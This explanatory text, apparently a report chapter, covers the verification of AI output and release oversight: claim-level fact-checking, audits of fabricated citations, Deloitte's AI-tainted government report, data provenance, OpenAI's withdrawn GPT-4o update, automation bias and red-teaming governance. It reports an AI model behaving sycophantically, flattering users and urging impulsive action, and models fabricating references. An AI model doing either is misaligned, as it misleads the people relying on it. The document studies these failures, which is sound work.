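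The splitter must also preserve mistakes in the text. If the text gives the wrong war for Bush's post, a language model might correct it to "Second World War" in its list of claims, and the error would disappear before anyone checked it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by instructing the model to copy every claim exactly, even if it seems wrong.

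### How well the procedure works

Splitting can be fairly reliable. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed 46 extracted facts on criteria that included faithfulness to the original text, and rated most of them highly. An extracted fact is faithful if the claim appears in the original text, so the false statement about the First World War would count. But splitting can still drop an important detail. One extracted fact kept the direction of a lymphoma risk but not its size, so checking that fact wouldn't reveal whether the original text had the size wrong.

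Some splitters miss more claims than others, and nobody will check the claims they miss. *Peerify* (2026) compared several and found that the better ones did well mainly because they missed fewer claims. The number of claims also depends on the splitter. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article, while five other models extracted 14 to 16. Error rates from different splitters therefore aren't comparable, since three errors would be 14% of 22 claims but 21% of 14.

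Finding the right evidence for a claim is harder than splitting the claim into parts. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part and marked the sentences in news articles that served as evidence for the label. A small language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true. The table gives its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to true and false rumours.

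| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with human labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

Splitting a text into claims clearly helped when each claim had its own evidence and a correct label. The gain from 0.564 to 0.587 could be due to chance. With repeated evidence and the model's own labels, splitting did much more harm than good, because one wrong label could make the final verdict wrong. A developer who splits a text but gives the checker the same documents for every claim may therefore get a worse result.

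Akhter and colleagues also recommend checkers that answer "not settled" when in doubt. The advice is sensible, though their results barely support it. Qwen left 16% of the parts unsettled and a more cautious checker left 35%, but their labels led to almost the same scores.

The labels need checking too. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and a judge model compared claims from the articles with Wikipedia. It labelled 68.4% supported, 1.2% contradicted and 30.5% unsettled. Leaving out the unsettled claims would raise the supported share to about 98%, a very flattering score for a model that made so many claims that Wikipedia doesn't confirm. But an unsettled claim may still be true, since Wikipedia leaves out a great deal.

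A person then reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and labelled only 24 claims contradicted, so at least nine of the judge's 33 "contradicted" labels were wrong. The judge did better on the other two labels, with agreement between 88% and 94%. A developer who deletes every "contradicted" claim without reading it could delete a fair number of true ones.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. For example, a model with low confidence in an exact date might give the decade.

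A text can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is supported. For example, a summary of a drug trial might report the benefits accurately but leave out a fatal side effect. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures how many items on a list of relevant facts the text covers.

Where no outside evidence is available, a developer can ask the model the same question several times and keep the claims that most of its answers repeat. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the less consistent half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims, the share that were correct rose from 72% to about 90%. This filtering removes half the text, and it doesn't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

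### Fabricated citations in the scientific record

Scientific papers offer a large-scale test of how much false information gets past people, because their references can be checked against databases that list most of the works a paper might cite. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three hold preprints, which authors post before journal review, and the fourth holds biomedical journal articles.

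The team searched for each cited title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. It then removed references to non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some real works still had no match, so the team measured how common this was before language models came into wide use and counted only the increase. It estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 by extending the trend from August to the end of the year.

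This method estimates how many references are fake but does not identify which ones. It also misses references that pair a real title with false authors. The team accepted an unmatched title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fabrication that other authors had copied could count as real.

Zhao and colleagues compared papers accepted by arXiv with 30,981 rejected ones and estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted got past its moderators. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped the rest because papers with fake references tend to have other faults. Journal review caught an even smaller share. When the team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

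*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes how Topaz and colleagues audited references in biomedical papers. The audit covered references with a DOI or a PubMed number, both permanent article identifiers. A program looked up each identifier and compared the result with the reference. If they didn't match, it searched four databases for the title, and the researchers used a language model and manual checks to remove false alarms. They called a reference fabricated only if the title appeared nowhere.

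Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit that found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) adds that 18 of one paper's 30 references were fake, and that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

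The two audits show the same trend, but their estimates of its scale differ by a factor of about 27. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated in August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. They skipped some 28 million references without an identifier, which could easily include many of the fakes, and counted only cases that passed several filters. Zhao and colleagues counted every unexplained rise in unmatched titles, some of which may have other causes. The true number could be far from either estimate.

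Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference, since paper mills and deliberate fraud are other possible sources. But both audits found that fabrications rose most sharply from mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues found more of them in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that models have become worse at citing, because wider use can easily produce more fabricated citations even if the error rate falls. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* combines six early studies in which 51% of 732 citations were fabricated. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, the later model GPT-4o fabricated 19.9% of 176 citations. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different subjects. GPT-4o's rate varied from 6% for depression to 29% for body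 dysmorphic disorder, a less familiar subject.

### What citation checkers miss

A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of its fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A checker has to compare the title and authors of the linked article with those in the reference.

Several free tools now check references, but they raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, of which 33 had serious faults. The tools missed between 1 and 15 of the faulty references and wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 good ones. RefChecker missed only one, but it flagged 36 good references. In 10,000 references with arXiv's estimated fabrication rate of 0.39%, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would find about 38 of the 39 fakes and flag about 5,000 genuine references. The test used only three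 documents, so the false-alarm rate could be quite different on others. Many of the errors come from misread PDF files or gaps in the databases.

Counting the suspicious references in each paper can narrow the search for fabricated citations. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched for the titles cited in papers from three language-technology conferences and flagged any reference without a match at least 90% similar. They flagged references in 2,950 papers, and manual checks confirmed a fabrication in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The checks confirmed fabrications in only 5% of papers with one flagged reference, but in 77% of those with four or more. An editor with little time could start with the papers with four or more flags, although most papers with confirmed fabrications had only one or two.

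Sakai and colleagues warn against punishing authors automatically, because a false entry may have come from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up a fake reference there may find it and conclude that it is real. The checker should therefore open the work itself rather than rely on finding its title in a list of citations.

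Finding out whether a cited work supports a claim also requires opening it. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first compares the claim with the cited paper's abstract, then looks for relevant passages in the full text if the abstract doesn't settle it. The program settled 67% of cases from the abstract alone, and about 87% of its verdicts were right on a test set of 91 claims.

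That result probably overstates how well the program works. The researchers who built the test set had GPT-3.5 create false claims by negating true ones, and a claim that directly contradicts its source is easier to catch than one that slightly exaggerates it. The program also obtained the full text of only 80.8% of the papers. Different models made different errors. When the abstract left a claim unsettled, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly marked it as supported 34% of the time, while GPT-5.4 tended to withhold judgement even when the abstract did support the claim.

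### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that enforces jobseekers' obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

Shortly before delivery, the team had used two AI tools for what seemed to be routine publishing tasks. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that staff had asked the tools to shorten a summary of a court case, and to complete and format citations using the team's source list. Staff had been trained to compare AI outputs with the source material. They reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

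An academic noticed the errors and alerted a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August. Emails and letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed don't exist, one of them on five pages. An article credited to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to justify a point about designing the computer system. If the journalist's enquiry was right, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare and didn't support that point. The court case summary contained errors too.

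The department complained that Deloitte had apologised without telling it that AI was the cause, and asked for the final payment of A$97,587.11 back, which Deloitte refunded. In September the firm sent a corrected version and said its findings and recommendations hadn't changed. The department published further corrections on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

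Deloitte may well be right that its recommendations stand, since much of the work concerned computer code and operating rules. But after a false reference is replaced with a real one, somebody still has to read the new source and confirm that it supports the sentence that cites it.

The team had a list of its sources, so a simple program could have compared each finished citation with the list and flagged any title or author that wasn't on it. Asking a model to "complete" a citation also encourages it to guess missing details, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give. It is safer to have an ordinary program format the citations and leave missing details blank until a person looks them up.

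### Checking information before the model uses it

A support model that finds last year's bonus in the company's files will repeat it accurately even if the bonus has since changed, so developers have to check the information they give a model as well as its output.

*Provenance* is the record of where a claim, document or dataset came from and how people or programs have changed it since. For each training example, the invoice company could record which supplier sent the scan, who typed the correct reading and when, and which programs later converted the file. It could also store a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Almost any edit changes the code, so a matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed, though not that its contents were right in the first place.

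Suppose the company has 100,000 invoices with readings that its clerks typed. It compares a random sample of 300 with the original scans and finds six wrong readings, or 2%. The true error rate is probably between 1% and 4%, so the model may be learning from about 2,000 wrong readings. A provenance record could help the company find the other errors. It might show, for example, that all six came from one office that writes the month before the day. The company could then correct that office's readings without retyping the other invoices.

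Comparing two datasets on the same subject can reveal errors that neither shows alone. *uCite* combined nine public datasets that record which medical papers cite which. One listed 1,645 references for a single paper, and 933 of them turned out to be unreliable. A plausibility rule might have flagged the total, but it couldn't have identified which references were unreliable.

Official databases also contain mistakes. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the records of the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive. In 229 cases, the library's data was wrong and the printed paper was correct. A tool that treated the database as ground truth would have wrongly counted all 229 as the authors' errors.

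A source that was sound when somebody checked it may not stay so. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* examined a small group of fraudulent articles that the journal had retracted. Other papers cited them about as often after the retraction (4.1 times each) as before it (4.3). A provenance record should therefore include the date of the last check, and a program can repeat the check before each release.

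Systems that search for documents while answering have less time for such checks, so the choice of sources matters a lot. Saeed and Razniewski restricted their web evidence to 133 websites that they had vetted, such as encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. Their program searched for each article's subject by name and didn't use the article's own wording, because a false claim in the article could have steered the search towards pages that repeated it. However, a short list of trusted sites will leave more true claims unconfirmed than the whole web would.

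They also blocked Wikipedia and its copies from the web search, since a copy would only repeat the evidence they already had. The same problem can arise inside a company. For example, a supplier's record, a payment note and an email might all give the same new bank account. If the provenance record shows that staff copied the first two from the email, the company has only one piece of evidence, from whoever sent that email.

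## Who reviews the findings and who can stop a release

A clerk at the invoice company might notice that all three records of a supplier's new bank account go back to one email. This prevents a bad payment only if someone then holds the payment and phones the supplier. A red-team report or a failed test is just as useless if nobody acts on it. The share of serious flaws that a company keeps out of its product is

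share stopped = share found × share of findings that lead to a fix or a delay

If testers find 80% of the serious flaws and managers act on half of those reports, the company stops 40% of the flaws. Finding 90% of the flaws would raise that to 45%, while acting on 90% of the existing reports would raise it to 72%.

Findings can go unused because nobody knows which part of the system to fix, or because the team that has to fix it is busy. Sometimes the right people get the warning and release the product anyway, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

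### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, it had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

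| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, mostly in tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, giving most weight to the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

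The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn good ratings. Users would therefore tend to like the new version whether or not its answers were good for them. The expert testers' impressions were more independent of the training but influenced the decision less.

OpenAI's rules also made the release easier to approve. The company couldn't launch a model that failed certain safety tests, most of which covered harm by malicious users. It used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it had no rule for what to do if a tester disliked the model's personality.

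In OpenAI's defence, "slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that cancelled every update that bothered someone would release very little. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious flaw that the tests miss, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 15% of the sound ones. When testers feel uneasy, the chance of a serious flaw is then about 17%, up from 5%. That is too low to justify cancelling the update but high enough to justify a few days' delay, during which testers could collect the replies that bothered them and compare the old and new versions. OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

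OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

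These were intentions, and OpenAI published them eight days after the release began. Still, the account is unusually frank. Willison (2025), a software developer, had criticised OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

### Automation bias

Someone who can stop a release still has to notice that something is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting mistakes: following bad advice, and overlooking a problem that the machine didn't flag. A release manager could make the second mistake by seeing that every automated check passed and reading no further.

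*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the first mistake among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts made estimates both on their own and with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They did some of the work under time pressure. The researchers counted how often the advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold.

AI advice reversed a judgement in 67 of the 560 assessments where it was given. In 29 of them the advice corrected a mistake, and in 38 it turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560). Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The results are descriptive because the sample had become too small for the planned statistical tests.

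The 7% figure probably understates how readily the experts gave way to wrong advice. An expert can make this mistake only when their first estimate is right and the advice is wrong, but the 7% is a share of all 560 assessments. If that situation had come up 150 times, for example, the experts would have given way in about a quarter of those cases.

An earlier experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that 27 radiologists read 40 cases, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings to 19.8%, from 79.7%. Even the very experienced readers got only 45.5% right, down from 82.3%.

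*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The mammogram results don't fit that pattern, so a developer shouldn't assume that professional reviewers are immune.

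Extra effort can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when a correction took extra work. Many approval forms take one click to approve but require a written explanation to reject. A company could instead require a short reason for either decision.

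It could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and that explanations help when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem. For a release decision, the reviewers might read 20 conversations and write down their concerns before opening the test results.

### When there is more to review than people can read

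Reviewers also need time. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

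The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Its total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
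| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the company later had about 310 in the same length of time. The number that finished the process without human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a roughly ninefold increase. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

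Despite this, the share of *reverts*, pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because if the company had been merging plainly broken code, someone would have had to remove it.

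The revert rate can't show that the remaining reviews were as good as before. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and a security hole or a badly organised program may cause no visible trouble for years. Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change, and AI makes repairs easy to write. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones.

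The revert rate may have stayed steady because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, because the reviews that people stopped doing had caught little, or because the missed faults have not surfaced yet. To find out more, the company could have experienced engineers closely read a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed and count the faults. It could do the same with a sample of changes that people approved without comment.

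One company with unlimited AI budgets may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests with a formal human review stayed at around 80% for those without signs of AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones, but weighting the data by contributor removed the gap. The review rate fell most clearly among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

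He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. The invoice company could let a machine approve a change to the colour of a button, but require a person to read every change to the payment rules.

### Who should do the testing

Testers inside the product team know the system best and can get a fault fixed the same day. But they usually report to the manager who has promised a release date, and they may have designed the feature they are testing. A separate team in the same company is under less pressure to approve the product, but it also understands the product less well, and if it starts testing a week before launch, its findings will be hard to act on. It makes sense for the product team to test throughout development and for the separate team to choose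 its own tests before release.

Outside experts can add knowledge and independence, but they usually have less access than the company's own staff. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, notes that a company's own assessment benefits from its access to relevant material. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) adds that independent evaluators can verify the company's claims and may be necessary for the riskiest systems. They can start from the internal results only if the company shares them.

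Governments can also act as outside testers. In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with government institutes in the US and the UK in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Under the US agreement, Microsoft will help develop shared methods and datasets for adversarial testing. That should make results easier to compare, but helping to develop a test does not by itself give anyone the authority to fail a product.

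In July 2026 Microsoft also launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now requires. EXTRA funds research on AI safety and security at 18 university laboratories on six continents. It also includes a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's red-team exercises in areas the company's own staff don't cover well.

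The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft can't direct the research towards results it would like, and the laboratories have no duty to test any particular Microsoft product. Announcements by NYU (2026) and Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, both give the amount as $25,000. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total was $450,000, which could pay for useful experiments but wouldn't fund many researchers for a year. The specialist network is more likely to affect a release, depending on how early Microsoft brings people in and what happens to their findings.

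Companies can also pay outsiders for each flaw they report, through a *bug bounty*. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The 562 recipients worked in 64 countries, and the average payment was about $7,900. Only some of these rewards were for security flaws involving AI.

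A bounty attracts people the company would never have thought to hire, and it pays only for results. It works best when a reporter can demonstrate the flaw, such as an email that changes a supplier's bank account. A tester who felt GPT-4o was slightly off would have had nothing to submit. Bounties also create more work for reviewers, and the number of AI-driven reports rose sharply in the second half of that year.

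### When red-teaming becomes a display

Critics of red-teaming sometimes call it security theatre. A company can hire testers, limit what they may examine, release the product on the planned date whatever they find, and then announce that experts tested it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, but that count doesn't answer the criticism because it doesn't measure how much difference the operations made.

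The same report also describes a finding that changed the product, which is better evidence. While testing its image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft found that the model might add children to a picture when the user hadn't asked for any, for example in a scene of people jumping on a trampoline. The team made its filters stricter to reduce the risk of worrying images of children, and accepted that the stricter filters would also block some harmless pictures.

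The company chose that example, so readers can't tell from it how often findings lead to changes. A sceptical customer could ask how many serious findings the testers reported, how many the company fixed before release, how many it knowingly left in place, and how many releases it delayed. A company whose testers have never delayed a release may have very good products, but it should be able to explain how a tester could delay one.

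### Written gates and named approvers

A written release gate, such as T-Tech's 5% limit on critical errors, sets the standard before anyone knows the result. If T-Tech's model had scored 6%, a manager who wanted to launch it would have had to argue openly for changing the limit, instead of just deciding that 6% was fine.

A gate can only stop the failures it measures, and GPT-4o passed the tests it was given. Automated gates can also disagree with people. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared a gate's verdicts on 60 cases with the grades of two people who hadn't seen those verdicts. The gate had passed 40 cases and failed 20. Across all 60, it agreed with one person 66.7% of the time, slightly more than expected by chance, and with the other 63.3% of the time, no more than expected by chance.

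The published agreement figures imply that the first person rejected 12 cases, six of which the gate had caught, and that the second rejected six, two of which the gate had caught. The gate rejected 20 cases in total, of which the first person accepted 14 and the second accepted 18. The two people agreed on 83.3% of the cases, so neither person's judgments are ground truth. The gate may also detect technical faults that a person reading the answer can't see. But a developer who relied on this gate alone would release some answers that at least one careful reader would reject.

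A named approver can consider evidence that no release gate measures, such as a tester's unease. Naming one person also prevents a committee from approving a release that none of its members would defend individually. However, the approver's bonus or reputation often depends on launching. One answer is to let the head of the product decide when to release, but allow a head of testing to impose a delay of up to a week. Only someone senior to both can overrule the delay, and they must give written reasons. The time limit keeps a cautious head of testing from blocking the product indefinitely.

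Large companies also have to decide which releases need this attention. Microsoft sends a product to a special review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury or restrict human rights. It counted more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Another process handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same period.

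With so many cases, sorting them matters as much as reviewing them. Microsoft's employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses their answers to select the requirements. This saves experts' time, but a team that misjudges its own product could end up with requirements that are too lenient. Microsoft has added quality checks to the process, and it could also send a random sample of the low-risk products for full review.

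### Publishing results and reviewing incidents

When a company publishes its test results, customers can compare them with their own experience and other researchers can find mistakes. Publication can also help attackers, which is why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but a company can avoid much of this risk by fixing a flaw before describing it. A company may also publish only flattering results. This is harder to prevent unless the company commits, before it runs the tests, to publishing a particular set of results.

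A review after an incident can reveal weaknesses in the approval process as well as the model, as OpenAI's review did. But people who know the outcome tend to exaggerate how clear the warnings were, and staff who expect blame may hide what they knew. Reviewing some *near misses* as well, where something could easily have gone wrong but didn't, therefore helps. Fewer people have a reason to be defensive about them, and there are usually more near misses than incidents.

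### What official guidance asks for

The best-known guidance in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, *map* identifies a system's risks in its setting, *measure* assesses them, and *manage* decides what to do about them. The outcomes it lists include regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers, and an explicit decision on whether development or deployment should proceed.

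In July 2024 NIST added a generative AI profile, which applies the framework to models that produce text, images and similar material. It focuses on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. Both documents are voluntary, though a customer could bind a supplier to them by contract.

NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency also published a concept note in April 2026 for a new profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

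Newer US guidance concentrates on incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. It uses the term "super intelligence" where NIST's earlier documents use "AI". Its ten voluntary practices include defining in advance how severe an incident is, running drills, working with independent evaluators, and building ways to shut an agent down quickly. After an incident, the organisation should check that its containment works before restarting the agent, and should notify the government.

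Some questions about responsibility remain open. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May. It lists as future work clarifying what model developers, deployers and users each have to do. For instance, if a support model misleads a customer, the company that trained it and the company that built the product may each expect the other to investigate.

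OCC (2026), a framework from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, sets out how bank examiners should evaluate banks' use of AI. It covers testing, human controls, outside suppliers, internal audit and *independent challenge*, in which people who didn't build a system question the case for using it. Because examiners will use the framework, a bank has more reason to follow it than an ordinary software company has to follow NIST's.

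The White House has a separate voluntary framework for the most powerful models. The order behind it asks companies to show new models to the government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finished the framework in August but hadn't published it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the tests covered or what would happen to a model that did badly.

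The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign the code must show their compliance in some other way. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

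The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all suppliers of general-purpose models. Microsoft, for example, has published a model card and a summary of the training data for MAI-Image-1. The safety and security chapter applies only to suppliers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing *systemic risk*. Signatories agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to report serious incidents.

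| Guidance or law | Whom it addresses | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Mainly organisations training or testing highly capable agents | No |
| OCC framework | Bank examiners | Guides their supervision of banks |
| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Suppliers of those models in the EU | Yes |
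| EU code, transparency and copyright chapters | Suppliers of general-purpose models | Voluntary to sign |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Suppliers of models with systemic risk | Voluntary to sign |

The invoice company buys its model from a supplier, so the EU code is addressed to the supplier, not the company. The supplier's documents may help the company choose a model and design tests, but it can't learn from them whether a stranger's email can change a bank account in its own records, or who in the office may stop the release if that can happen.
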